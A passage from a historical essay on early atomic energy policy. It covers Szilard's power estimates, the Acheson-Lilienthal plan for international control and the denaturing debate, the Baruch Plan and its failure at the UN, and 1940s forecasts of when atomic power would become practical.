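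Other cuts were plainly political. The censors removed the warning that surprise use against Japan might "easily destroy all our chances of success" in reaching an agreement, and the closing appeal for a policy aimed at international control. They covered one sentence so heavily with ink and typed crosses that Wellerstein could not read it until he found an original copy in 2014. In it the committee feared that early, unannounced use "might cause other nations to regard us as a nascent Germany". (He is not certain of "nascent".)

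Readers in 1946 could still see both passages about the benefits and learn that power and radioisotopes would follow once nations had made atomic war impossible. The warning that surprise use would make other countries distrustful also remained, in milder words. But readers could not see the committee's bluntest statement that the bombing might already have ruined the chance of making atomic war impossible.

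Someone also cut a longer passage, but Wellerstein could not establish who. In it, the committee predicted a "second stage" in which the country would convert the common isotopes of uranium and thorium into fissile material and have a substantial stockpile of bombs in five or six years. Szilard, a committee member, based his forecast of abundant electricity on the same conversion.

### Szilard's power figures

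When Szilard heard about fission in January 1939, he wrote in a letter that people might use it to make power and radioisotopes in quantity, and "unfortunately also perhaps" bombs. *Leo Szilard*, a biography from the US government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, quotes the letter.

Szilard developed the comparison in a talk, *Atomic Energy, a Source of Power or a Source of Trouble*, which survives in two undated drafts. The library that keeps his papers lists it as a speech he gave in Spokane, Washington, in 1947. That date fits the second draft, which refers to John McCloy as president of the World Bank, a post McCloy took up in March 1947.

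Szilard told his audience that, many months after the war, a colleague had remarked that they were not giving enough thought to peacetime applications. When Szilard asked which application he had in mind, the colleague said atomic power for driving warships. Szilard had also noticed that eight people testified to a Senate committee before he did, and none of them mentioned peacetime uses. He agreed with them that the bomb might overshadow such uses for decades, but the omission offended his "sense of proportions". Unlike Franck's committee, he treated electricity as the most important benefit.

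He started with uranium-235. In one pre-war year the United States imported 400 tons of uranium, which contains nearly three tons of that isotope, and he thought a plant might extract two tons a year. That would generate an average of 1.25 million kilowatts of electricity, as much as the Tennessee Valley Authority produced in 1944.

The energy of fission gives a check on this. Each fission releases about 200 million electron volts, or 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and a kilogram of uranium-235 holds about 2.56 × 10²⁴ nuclei:

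1 kilogram → 8.2 × 10¹³ joules

2 American tons (1,814 kilograms) → 1.5 × 10¹⁷ joules

1.5 × 10¹⁷ joules over one year (3.16 × 10⁷ seconds) → 4.7 million kilowatts of heat

Szilard's 1.25 million kilowatts of electricity is about 27 per cent of that heat, a reasonable share for a steam plant of the 1940s.

Supplies of uranium-235 were limited, so he expected more from plutonium, which comes from the other 99 per cent of natural uranium. He assumed that output would grow geometrically. This is physically possible if reactors make more fissile material than they use, because the surplus can start further reactors. If the country made one ton in 1947 and doubled its output every year, it would make sixteen tons in 1951. If doubling took three years, it would reach that level in 1959. After that, he said, the country need not hesitate to burn some 20 tons a year, which would give about 15 million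 kilowatts, equal to the entire pre-war electricity production of the United States.

By the same arithmetic, 20 tons of plutonium yields about 46 million kilowatts of heat, and 15 million is 32 per cent of that. The two estimates do not quite match, because plutonium and uranium-235 release almost the same energy per kilogram, so ten times as much fuel should give 12.5 million kilowatts rather than 15 million. He may have rounded up, or he may have included a little of the heat that reactors give off while they make plutonium. He told his listeners that making plutonium yields more heat than burning it, and if he had counted all of that heat, his total would have passed 25 million. Both estimates also assume that every nucleus splits. Some absorb a neutron and stay whole, so a real station would need more fuel, but the figures are sound as orders of magnitude.

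Szilard then asked what the electricity would cost. Atomic energy would only replace the furnace, since a power station would still need steam or hot gas, turbines and generators. He pointed out that even if coal were free, electricity from a steam plant would cost about 4½ mills per kilowatt-hour as it left the station (a mill is a tenth of a cent). Atomic electricity would therefore cost more than hydroelectric power, even with free fuel. With coal at $10 a ton, the price in England, the cost of electricity from a steam plant rose to about 9½ mills, because a good plant burned roughly a pound of coal, worth five mills, for each kilowatt-hour.

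So atomic power had a margin of about five mills to compete with expensive coal. Szilard expected the margin to grow as miners' wages rose towards those of other skilled workers. England, with its expensive coal, and Russia and China, with their poor transport, might want atomic power sooner than the United States did. He had "little doubt" that it would eventually displace other fuels in American power stations too. His case was weakest on the cost of building a reactor, which he did not estimate, though he conceded that atomic electricity might not sell at 4½ mills for some time.

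### Thirty million deaths and one chance in ten

"Unfortunately", Szilard said again, plutonium was also the chief ingredient of atomic bombs. The 20 tons that would supply the country's pre-war electricity for a year would make about 900 bombs at the 20 kilograms that Franck's committee had assumed, and nearly 3,000 at the six kilograms or so in the Nagasaki bomb. He asked whether the country could risk having atomic power unless it was safe from bombs, and whether it could be safe from bombs unless it could count on peace.

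The first draft breaks off there. In the second he added that thirty million Americans lived in cities of more than 250,000 people and might all die in a single sudden attack. Another thirty million lived in metropolitan areas and would be in danger. The government could move thirty to sixty million people into new, scattered cities for about $20 billion a year over ten years, but he doubted that this would protect them against future weapons. An enemy might explode giant bombs off the Pacific coast and let the wind carry radioactive material across the continent, which would kill everyone in the cities but leave the cities undamaged.

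Szilard did not think ordinary diplomacy could meet this danger, because diplomats aimed only to lengthen the interval between wars. If another world war had to come before permanent peace, he said, most physicists would pray for it to come early, while the weapons were less terrible. Most of them believed that only a miracle could bring permanent peace without another war. Fermi had once defined a miracle as an event with a probability of less than ten per cent. Szilard took this as a joke about how people underestimate unlikely events, and gave such a peace one chance in ten.

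He had no basis for the one-in-ten chance of lasting peace comparable to his calculation of the kilowatts. But if atomic power is safe only in a lasting peace, the same odds apply to it. His audience heard that atomic electricity would probably be cheap enough to replace coal, and that they had about one chance in ten of enjoying it safely.

### The argument and its weak premise

Written out as steps, the argument runs like this:

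1. Atomic energy can provide benefits large enough to matter, including electricity on a national scale.
2. The materials and plants that provide the electricity can also provide bombs.
3. While nations expect to fight one another, they will race to build bombs, and neither secrecy, control of the ore nor any military defence will protect their cities.
4. So nobody can safely have atomic electricity until a lasting peace, or at least an effective system of control, has removed the prospect of atomic war.
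5. Nobody will develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes until it is safe.
6. So atomic plenty depends on peace.

Franck's committee and Szilard gave reasons for the first four steps but not for the fifth, which the conclusion depends on. Step 4 is a reason to want peace before building power stations, but someone could still build them first.

Governments also developed peaceful uses of atomic energy without waiting for peace. In late 1947, Szilard wrote that Russia and the United States were deadlocked and had made no appreciable progress towards a settlement in the two years since the war. That year, according to the Atomic Energy Commission, the reactor laboratory at Oak Ridge was supplying radioisotopes for tracer research across the country in medicine, agriculture, biology, metallurgy and industry. These were the benefits that Franck's committee had ranked highest, and they were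 arriving without a treaty. In another early report to Congress, the Commission described pressing ahead with fissile material and better weapons, and in the next sentence it said the same of peacetime uses. By 1965 its annual report had a chapter on the nuclear defence effort followed by one on civilian nuclear power.

Szilard's anecdote about warships was a fair guide to what happened. Argonne National Laboratory, which took over the Chicago project's reactor work, was designing naval reactors by 1949. Eilbert found that the university's researchers were at first delighted with their Navy contracts, which left them "complete freedom" to plan their work. The Jeffries committee had expected military and civilian work to proceed together, which proved more accurate than the Franck committee's view, a few months later, that the civilian benefits depended on peace.

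One reasonable defence of the argument is that it was about safety. On this reading, Szilard was advising people not to rely on atomic power without peace, and governments that went ahead took the risk he had described. No country has used an atomic weapon in war since Nagasaki, which counts somewhat against the committee's belief that an arms race was likely to lead to war, though the world may have been lucky. The point about competing uses also has some support. After the Soviet test in August 1949, Argonne's scientists complained that hurried naval work and the growing share of secret projects were crowding out basic research.

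But the defence weakens the hope that the promise would persuade people to accept control. Voters who wanted cancer treatment and cheap electricity could have them, or at least try for them, without giving up any national sovereignty. The conditional argument gave these voters a reason to fear the bomb, but the warning had already done that.

Oppenheimer distrusted the appeal to benefits for a different reason. In *The fix we are in* (1945), a speech to the Los Alamos scientists on 2 November, he complained about people who "try to wiggle out" of the crisis by saying that the real importance of atomic energy lay in its benefits. He expected those benefits to include "all that we think, and more", but thought that dwelling on them made the danger seem less urgent. In *Atomic Weapons* (1946), he wrote that the weapons themselves could be a great hope, and that people who spoke of the field's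 great promise sometimes meant power and radiation when they might have meant peace. He considered peace the most important thing that atomic energy could bring about, because the weapons made it so necessary.

Szilard had also come to see that the benefits might undermine the peace. In a speech dated 10 January 1947, he supposed that nations did agree on international control. If the new authority did its job, there would be atomic power plants all over the world in ten or fifteen years, many of them on Russian soil. He doubted that anyone could stop a government from seizing the plants in its own country, and wondered whether the United States would then try to keep the number of plants as low as possible. He concluded that everything would depend on incentives, since no force short of war could compel either great power to keep its word. As an incentive, he proposed that the United States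 put about ten per cent of its national income, some $15 billion a year, into building a world community. Russia might receive $5 billion of it.

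## Atomic benefits as the incentive for international control

By January 1947, when Szilard decided that international control would depend on incentives, the United States had spent seven months promoting a plan that relied on one. Franck's committee had asked people to accept control before enjoying the benefits of atomic energy, but Lilienthal's board, which designed the new plan, thought the benefits could help create that control. The board proposed an international agency that would keep possession of the materials for bombs and attract able scientists by building the peaceful atomic industry itself.

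On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no adequate military defence against atomic weapons could exist and that no single nation could keep a monopoly of them. They called for international control, and in January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created a commission, separate from the American AEC, to work out how to achieve it. Secretary of State James Byrnes needed a policy to take to the UN commission, so he appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which turned to a board of consultants chaired by Lilienthal. Oppenheimer was the board's only physicist. Zaidi and Dafoe's history of the early control proposals, *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), describes him as the consultants' real leader.

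### Why the board gave up on inspection

The consultants started with the idea most people had in 1946, which was to outlaw the bomb, leave reactors and plants under national control, and send inspectors to check on them. They studied it in some detail with help from a technical committee from the Manhattan Project and unanimously rejected it.

In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* the consultants explained that inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the bomb, because a check at any single point was too unreliable. A single diffusion plant, which separates uranium-235 by pumping uranium gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where a country's scientists, and probably its students, were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.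 They also expected officials to obstruct, threaten or bribe the inspectors, or at least to face accusations of doing so.

An inspector would also need to know as much as the people he was inspecting. If a country's engineers found a new way of separating isotopes and kept it secret, an inspector would not know what to look for.

But the consultants thought the politics mattered more than any of this. They believed that as long as countries owned plants they could convert to making bombs, they would compete for uranium more fiercely than for oil, and no inspectorate could cope with the resulting suspicion. The consultants therefore looked for a way to take the dangerous work out of national control altogether. They still wanted inspection, but only as part of a system that left inspectors much less to do.

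### Recruiting the controllers

The argument for including the benefits was partly about staffing. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called looking for evidence of other people's bad faith an "immense and dreary task", and the motive for making a career of it "pathetically inadequate". It compared the likely recruits to the men who had joined the squads enforcing Prohibition, and contrasted them with the able young people who had gone into the airlines, where they could expect their prospects to grow with the business. If the control agency also designed reactors, searched for ore and produced radioisotopes, it could offer careers like those in the airlines.

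Good staff doing real development work would be better at detecting evasion. The wartime separation plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of electricity, which made a copy hard to hide. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* pointed out that no law of nature required such plants to be so large. If somebody invented a compact one, the controllers had to be the first to know, and their best chance would be to try to invent it themselves. For the same reason, they would have to study atomic explosives.

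Some responsible people had suggested to the consultants that if the dangers so outweighed the benefits, governments could instead bury the whole subject and make research on it illegal. The consultants replied that nobody could police curiosity out of existence and that attempts to do so led to inquisitions. They wrote that a good control system would exploit curiosity as a jiu-jitsu wrestler uses his opponent's own thrusts. They admitted that some of the hoped-for benefits might prove illusory.

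Acheson's committee agreed, writing in the opening letter of the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) that an agency with only "police-like powers" offered little hope of security.

This argument is made more plausible by the bomb project itself, which had attracted talented people with an exciting technical problem. But it concerns the incentives of physicists and engineers. A government deciding whether to hand over its uranium mines weighs different reasons, and the consultants said much less about those.

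### How ownership turns a mine into a warning

The agency would be called the Atomic Development Authority. As the consultants described it in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, and it would run the mines and refineries. It would also own the separation plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Governments that wanted to run safer reactors would apply for a licence and lease the fuel, which would remain the Authority's property. (Eisenhower revived a much weaker version of this arrangement in 1953, with his proposal for an international fuel bank.)

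Ownership was supposed to spare inspectors their hardest task, which was judging intentions. If a treaty allowed countries to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a new mine would still have to discover where the ore was going. If only the Authority could mine uranium, the new mine would be illegal whatever its owners said it was for, and other countries could treat it as what the consultants called a "red light". The same reasoning applied to a reactor that made plutonium, or to any interference with the Authority's own plants.

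*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* set six requirements for any plan for international control. One was that the plan provide unambiguous danger signals early enough for other nations to act. The consultants accepted that a government might hide one mine or one plant, but they did not believe it could hide the whole sequence from ore to bomb on a scale large enough to threaten anyone. So they expected to need systematic inspection only for raw materials.

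This made the plan depend heavily on geology. A mine could serve as a warning signal only if someone saw it, so the Authority's geologists needed a right of access to any region on earth. The consultants were somewhat reassured by their belief that rich deposits were few. American officials were similarly reassured about the Soviet Union. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Groves and others thought it lacked enough high-grade uranium to build a bomb soon, and that using its poorer ore would take a revolution in extraction methods. The Soviet test of 1949 proved them wrong.

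In January 1947 Szilard raised another weakness, that governments could seize the plants on their own soil. The consultants' answer was a "strategic balance", in which the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations so that no country would have a decisive lead if the agreement collapsed. They also required that a nation such as the United States remain relatively secure if everything failed. Oppenheimer opposed giving an international body its own stock of atomic bombs because it would offer "the most terrible temptation to national seizure".

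### What nations could still do for themselves

A complete world monopoly would have been simpler to define, but the consultants thought it would be bureaucratic, irritating and probably impossible to get anyone to accept, so they tried to reserve as few activities as possible for international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* called an activity dangerous if it solved, or with subtle alterations could solve, one of the three main problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing fissile material of sufficient quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. Work with amounts too small to matter for a weapon could count as safe.

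| Safe enough for nations and companies | Reserved for the Authority |
|---|---|
| Using radioisotopes as tracers in science, medicine and industry | Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium |
| Running small reactors on denatured fuel, for research and for making radioisotopes | Enriching uranium-235 |
| Running power reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts on denatured fuel, with some supervision | Running reactors that make plutonium, and plants that extract it |
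| | Research and development on atomic explosives |

The consultants were least sure about the power reactors. These reactors would count as safe only if they burned denatured fuel and contained no extra uranium or thorium that neutrons could turn into new fissile material. Designers might build the structure from iron or lead and make it impossible to remove, so that nobody could secretly add uranium later.

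A government that wanted bombs from such a reactor would have to shut it down, remove the intensely radioactive fission products from the fuel, separate the fissile material from its denaturant, and build a weapons plant. The consultants estimated that this might take two or three years and would yield a few bombs. Other countries would have that long to respond if they noticed the shutdown.

They also estimated that every kilowatt from safe reactors would require about one kilowatt from dangerous ones. Each fission in natural uranium releases between two and three neutrons. One of them has to cause another fission to keep the reaction going, and roughly one of the others is absorbed by uranium-238, which then turns into plutonium. So each fission in a dangerous reactor produces about one plutonium nucleus, and splitting that nucleus later in a safe reactor releases about as much energy as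 the original fission.

Under the plan, an international body would generate about half of all atomic power if it ever became important. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to design production reactors that ran hot enough to make electricity. It would then have vast amounts of power to sell inside its member states' economies and would have to decide where to put the plants. The consultants acknowledged that it would be hard to work out how an international agency could do this, but they expected a solution to be found. They presented the electricity as a benefit of the plan, but a government with a centrally planned economy could easily see the Authority as a foreign power company on its territory.

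### Oppenheimer's argument from inseparability

In a May 1946 talk called "Atomic Explosives", Oppenheimer argued that atomic energy could be easier to control because its good and bad uses were so hard to separate. Most people thought this made control harder, but he called it "precisely the central vital element that can make effective action possible". He later published the talk in a book of his lectures, Oppenheimer (1955), *The Open Mind*.

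He did not lay the argument out in steps, but it can be put together from the talk and from the plan he was defending:

1. Anyone who wants to make bombs needs the same ore, plants and skills as someone who wants to run an atomic industry.
2. So an agency that runs the industry holds most of what a bomb-maker would need.
3. Running the industry also gives the agency able staff, up-to-date knowledge and an ordinary reason to have people working in many countries.
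4. A country that starts its own version of this work gives itself away, since it has no legitimate need to do so.
5. The agency can therefore prevent atomic armament largely by doing constructive work.

This would not be possible with a purely military technology, such as a nerve gas unrelated to any civilian chemical. The control agency would have nothing to build and no one to trade with, so it would again be limited to policing.

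Oppenheimer said openly that the plan would set up a world government in this one field, with no legal veto and a partial surrender of national sovereignty. He agreed that permanent peace required world government but doubted that it could be achieved directly. Atomic energy seemed to him a good place to start because the field was new and had few vested interests or national traditions. He called the phrase "international control of atomic energy" a sort of code because he saw the real problem as preventing war.

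The weak point of inseparability is that a country giving up the means of making bombs must also give up independent control of its atomic electricity and trust the Authority with both. Whether joining is worthwhile depends on how valuable the electricity and other benefits are. In the same talk, Oppenheimer admitted that nobody knew whether atomic power would pay, telling his audience, "We don't have a tree with fruit".

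### Denaturing

The plan left about half of atomic power to nations, on the assumption that denaturing would make their fuel unusable in bombs. Franck's committee had also mentioned denaturing as a safeguard. The consultants had written that it worked for both uranium-235 and plutonium, although future developments might change this. They said removing the denaturant would take a large effort, though a smaller one than Oak Ridge or Hanford had.

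After the State Department published the plan on 28 March 1946, some of the public thought scientists had found a way to make atomic fuel harmless. Groves called together twelve experts from the Manhattan Project to correct this belief. They included Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, who had both served on Lilienthal's board, as well as Compton, Seaborg and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos. The department released their statement on 9 April, and it now accompanies *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

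They explained that removing the denaturant would require a plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller. Building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. A country that already had such a plant could have bombs within months, so it would be unwise to count on even a year's delay unless the world was reasonably sure that no such plants existed. The consultants' figure of two or three years therefore depended on the Authority keeping all the separation plants for itself, as the rest of the plan required.

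The experts also said that in some cases denatured material would still explode, only much less effectively. They could not say which cases, because the technical facts were secret, so readers could not check the claim. A year later, on 29 April 1947, Oppenheimer (1947) told the UN commission's control committee, in *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*, that neither he nor, as far as he knew, any American colleague could tell how useful denaturants would be. He was confident that they would be of some use but certain that they could not provide a complete system of control. He suggested that the agency's laboratories might test denaturing by trying to make denatured material explode. He also wanted the agency to have a monopoly on developing reactors that used large amounts of explosive "or potentially explosive" material, which would probably include some of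 the power reactors that Lilienthal's board had been ready to license.

Denaturing works fairly well for uranium. The denaturant, uranium-238, cannot sustain a chain reaction with fast neutrons, so enough of it makes the mixture useless for a practical bomb. But even here the consultants overlooked or left out the fact that a power reactor running on denatured uranium, like any reactor that contains uranium-238, would make plutonium that chemists could extract.

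For plutonium, the only denaturant available in quantity was plutonium-240, which forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting. It makes a bomb harder to design because its nuclei sometimes split spontaneously and release neutrons. These can start the chain reaction before the bomb has fully come together, which reduces the explosion. Los Alamos ran into this problem in 1944 and dealt with it by bringing the plutonium together much faster. Fast neutrons also split plutonium-240, so adding it does not dilute the explosive the way uranium-238 does. The mixture can still be used in a nuclear weapon, though the weapon may be weaker or less predictable.

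Zaidi and Dafoe write that denaturing, as the board intended it, is not technically possible. That is fair for plutonium but too sweeping for uranium, which a country would at least have to enrich again. The board's error mattered because plutonium was to be the main product of the Authority's reactors. If plutonium cannot be denatured, a national reactor that burns it is dangerous by the board's own test, and much more than half of atomic power would have to stay with the Authority. The plan would therefore have asked governments to give up considerably more than the board told them.

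### Baruch's punishments

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch, who was seventy-five and had advised several presidents, did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. According to OSTI's *International Control*, part of a US government history of the bomb project, he eventually adopted the plan from Lilienthal's board largely as it stood, but made one major change by putting enforcement at the centre. The board had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that the Soviet Union could not be trusted.

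Bernard Baruch began his speech on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead", and he promised that science could also be "a giant help to humanity". *The Spectator (1946)* remarked drily that there had been just room for one more great speech on the horrors of the bomb and the magnificent prospects of peaceful atomic energy. It asked for a truce to great speeches and a close study of the facts.

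*The Baruch Plan* (1946) keeps most of the powers that the board gave the Authority, and its duty to foster beneficial uses. Baruch added a list of international crimes, including possessing a bomb, separating material fit for one, and seizing the Authority's plants. Punishment was to be immediate and certain. The UN Charter allowed the five great powers to veto Security Council enforcement, so he proposed that no country should be able to use a veto to protect itself after violating the agreement. He said speed was necessary because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might produce a bomb in twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He also warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

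The United States would not stop making bombs or dispose of the ones it had until the control system was operating and the punishments were in place. The change would come in stages, and one of the Authority's earliest tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium.

Zaidi and Dafoe see more changes than OSTI does. They think Baruch reduced the Authority's role in favour of private mining companies, and that an early survey gave the United States a hidden veto, since it would learn about Soviet resources before giving up much itself and could then withdraw. Baruch's wording partly supports them. He wanted the Authority to have "dominion" over ore, with the form of control depending on the deposit, whereas the board had wanted the Authority to do all the mining. But the board had also wanted to deal with raw materials early, so the difficulty over stages was already in its plan.

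The dispute over the veto took up a great deal of time, though the veto may not have mattered. Acheson, the journalist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace all pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, with or without a vote. General Andrew McNaughton, the Canadian delegate, told the commission that using force against a great power meant war. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

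### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June. A cable sent that evening by the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946) summarises his proposal. Countries would sign a convention promising never to use atomic weapons, to stop producing and keeping them, and to destroy their stocks within three months. One committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information, and another would consider how to police the ban. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have given up its bombs before negotiating about control, under a treaty of the kind that Lilienthal's board had called hopeless. On 24 July Gromyko rejected the American plan "either as a whole or in separate parts".

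The gap seemed to narrow in the autumn. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, had written to Moscow that his side looked weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Stalin told an American journalist in late October that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent inspection bodies. The historian David Holloway, who describes these exchanges from Stalin's files in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, warns that Stalin's care over the wording does not mean he thought an agreement was possible or wanted one.

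Baruch pressed for a vote before the end of the year, although several friendly delegations wanted more time to seek unanimity. On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In *1946*, his report for the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946) called the result a triumph for the American plan and the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. His account was too hopeful, as the commission's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* (1946) records that the Soviet representative had stated three days before the vote that he had taken no part in discussing the draft. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and the plan got no further than a request for more study.

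The larger disagreement came into the open the following spring. In *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission*, written in 1948 as the talks ended, the sociologist Edward Shils traces several reversals in the Soviet position. On 18 February 1947 Gromyko submitted amendments that accepted international management of existing plants. On 5 March he called management "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and an attempt by American capitalists to dominate the Soviet economy. In June he proposed inspection instead, but inspectors would normally visit only the plants that a government had declared, and Shils could not see how they would ever come to suspect undeclared ones.

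### Why the plan failed

Oppenheimer came to think that the benefits had been a poor incentive. In *International Control of Atomic Energy* (Oppenheimer, January 1948), he wrote that people had asked from the beginning whether there was any good in the atom, and that the answer was a "conditional and temporizing" yes beside the plain fact of the bomb. He wrote that useful power was years or decades away, and that research tools would help people only gradually. Neither could mean much to hungry, homeless people in ruined countries, and an honest person could hardly have told them otherwise. He had found real enthusiasm for working together on atomic energy only among professional scientists.

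This fits the board's argument about staffing, because the board had hoped to recruit scientists, but it also shows that the argument could do little to win over governments. Oppenheimer did not think the remoteness of the benefits was the main reason for the failure. He wrote that Soviet refusal to cooperate was "a most essential part of a true answer", and he also blamed the way the talks began. The Americans and British had kept the bomb secret from their Soviet ally during the war, and afterwards they left the subject to UN delegates, when he thought heads of state should have discussed it directly.

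The Soviet complaint about foreign management was probably sincere in part. An Authority that owned the mines, ran the largest reactors and sold about half the atomic electricity would have had real power inside a planned economy, and the United States and its friends had a majority at the UN. Skobel'tsyn wrote in 1946 that any controlling body would "in reality" probably be American. But this does not easily explain the timing. Gromyko denounced management almost a year after Lilienthal's board had published its plan, and only two weeks after he had seemed to accept management. The plants he offered to put under management in February were existing ones, and therefore American. Shils thought Moscow had simply been slow to decide what it wanted.

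Mistrust explains more, and both sides had rational grounds for it. Any survey thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where Soviet mines and factories were, and therefore where to bomb. Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and the secrecy of its ore, and that Baruch was asking to see both before committing to a deal. If the Americans handed over their bombs and technical knowledge early, Stalin might take the knowledge and abandon the agreement. Better drafting could have reduced these problems, but one side would still have had to make concessions first.

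The American monopoly probably mattered most, because Stalin was unwilling to accept it. He had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, seven months before Lilienthal's board finished its work. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew Truman wouldn't either. A recollection after so long is not proof, but it is consistent with Stalin's actions. Many American officials had also lost interest in international control. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration, like the Soviet government, was negotiating mainly for propaganda, and that the talks faced so many obstacles that removing one would not have saved them. They can imagine success only in very different circumstances, for instance if Stalin had died in 1945 and more accommodating leaders had succeeded him.

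Some critics thought the benefits themselves had made an agreement harder to reach. Without large reactors, there would be no need for an international power company, and an authority would not have to watch for diverted fuel. Scientists at Chicago and elsewhere therefore proposed a moratorium on large-scale atomic power, much as Franck's committee had been willing to do without atomic electricity. Shils agreed that a moratorium would remove the problem of diversion, but pointed out that it would still require aerial surveys and a large international staff to watch the mines. The Soviet Union had already refused to let an international body survey its minerals.

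## Forecasts of atomic power and what happened

The world would have lost little from a moratorium on atomic power stations if useful power was as remote as Oppenheimer thought in January 1948. Others were promising more power, and sooner, but they were generally not the people who gave the gravest warnings about the bomb. The scientists who gave warnings and also advised the government tended to give late dates for atomic power and to doubt that it would be cheap. Most of the boldest promises came from journalists, magazine editors and one financier, though one of the earliest and boldest came from a physicist.

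### Cheap uranium in 1940

R. M. Langer of the California Institute of Technology described a coming uranium age in *Collier's* in 1940 and again in *Popular Mechanics* in January 1941. According to a summary by Ptak, a dealer in old science books, the first article predicted that uranium would be so cheap to produce that charging for it would make no economic sense, and that the plenty would lead to utopia and eliminate wars. Franck's committee took the opposite view five years later, deciding that peace had to come before the plenty.

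Other physicists had already made more modest forecasts. In 1939 R. B. Roberts and J. B. H. Kuper compared uranium with coal in the *Journal of Applied Physics*, and the *New York Times* reported their argument that October in a column reprinted in Atomic Insights' *Myth Buster*. A pound of uranium oxide sold for about $2, roughly the price of a ton of coal at the mine, and held about 8.5 times as much energy per dollar as coal. That figure is close to what one gets by assuming that only the uranium-235 splits. Roberts and Kuper did not expect the advantage to last if uranium came into wide use, because replacing the 500 million tons of coal that Americans burned each year would take 15,000 per cent more uranium, which would drive up the price and soon exhaust the high-grade ore.

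Copperud (1940) wrote in *Is Atomic Energy Nearer?*, published in *Scientific American* in July 1940, that physicists were playing down "some fabulous claims". So physicists disagreed about atomic plenty before anyone had built a reactor and before most of them had begun to worry publicly about a bomb.

### What the government's advisers expected

By the summer of 1945, Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Lawrence knew a good deal more than Langer had. In their report for the Interim Committee, quoted in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they called large power units "a program for the near future". They thought demonstration units could be running within a few years, but that fitting them into the economy would take much longer. They expected atomic power largely to supplement coal and oil rather than compete with them. They found "no foundation in current science" for small, light units that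 could drive a car or an aircraft. They also thought atomic energy would probably be worth more as a tool for research than as a source of power.

Albert Einstein, who had not worked on the bomb, was vaguer and gloomier. In the autumn of 1945 he wrote in *Control of Atomic Bomb* that an atomic war might kill two-thirds of the people on earth, although he expected enough thinking people and books to survive for civilisation to recover. He said nobody could estimate when atomic energy would have constructive uses. Since he did not foresee a great boon "for a long time", he had to call it a menace for the present. He thought this might be just as well, because fear might push nations to put their affairs in order. He was bolder than the four advisers about vehicles, and had no doubt that somebody would eventually run a car or an aeroplane on atomic energy.

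Oppenheimer gave the most precise forecast in April 1947, in the testimony to the UN commission's control committee in which he also admitted how little anyone knew about denaturing. Oppenheimer began by saying that everyone who looked into the peaceful uses was rather disappointed to find them "so extremely vague and so conjectural". He then offered three dates, which he called guesses:

1. Within five years, and possibly much sooner, someone would demonstrate usable electricity from a reactor.
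2. In about ten years, and certainly in less than twenty, atomic energy might do special jobs for which cost hardly mattered, such as propelling ships or running a station near the north pole.
3. Only in thirty to fifty years would it substantially supplement the world's general power resources.

He gave so late a date for the third stage because of the fuel. He told the committee that the fundamental constants of physics set a time scale for making reasonable quantities of it. He did not show the calculation, but its general form is easy to reconstruct. Of the two or three neutrons from each fission, one has to keep the reaction going and another has to replace the nucleus that split, so only the remainder, after losses, can enlarge the stock of fuel. Suppose a reactor gains one extra fissile nucleus for every five it splits, and splits a quarter of its fuel each year. The stock then grows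 by 5 per cent a year:

doubling time: ln 2 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 14 years

time to grow tenfold: ln 10 ÷ ln 1.05 ≈ 47 years

These inputs are illustrative, and a better reactor would shorten the wait. But the number of available neutrons limits any reactor's gain, so money alone could not have sped up the process as it had sped up the bomb.

### The advisory committee's statement of 1948

The following year the General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, published its own outlook in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Fourth Semiannual Report* (1948). The committee's members also included Fermi, Seaborg and James Conant, the chemist who was president of Harvard and had helped to run the bomb project. The commission prefaced the outlook with a complaint about "unwarranted optimism" over the technical difficulties and the time needed to overcome them.

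The committee explained that every existing reactor still threw its heat away. A power reactor would need materials that could withstand high temperatures and intense radiation. Ideally, they would also absorb few neutrons, since a reactor that lost neutrons would need a larger investment in fuel. The AEC had authorised two reactors that should produce some power within two or three years, but the committee wrote that neither could "conceivably rate as an economic producer". It thought fairly practical reactors for special purposes might exist on an experimental basis within a decade.

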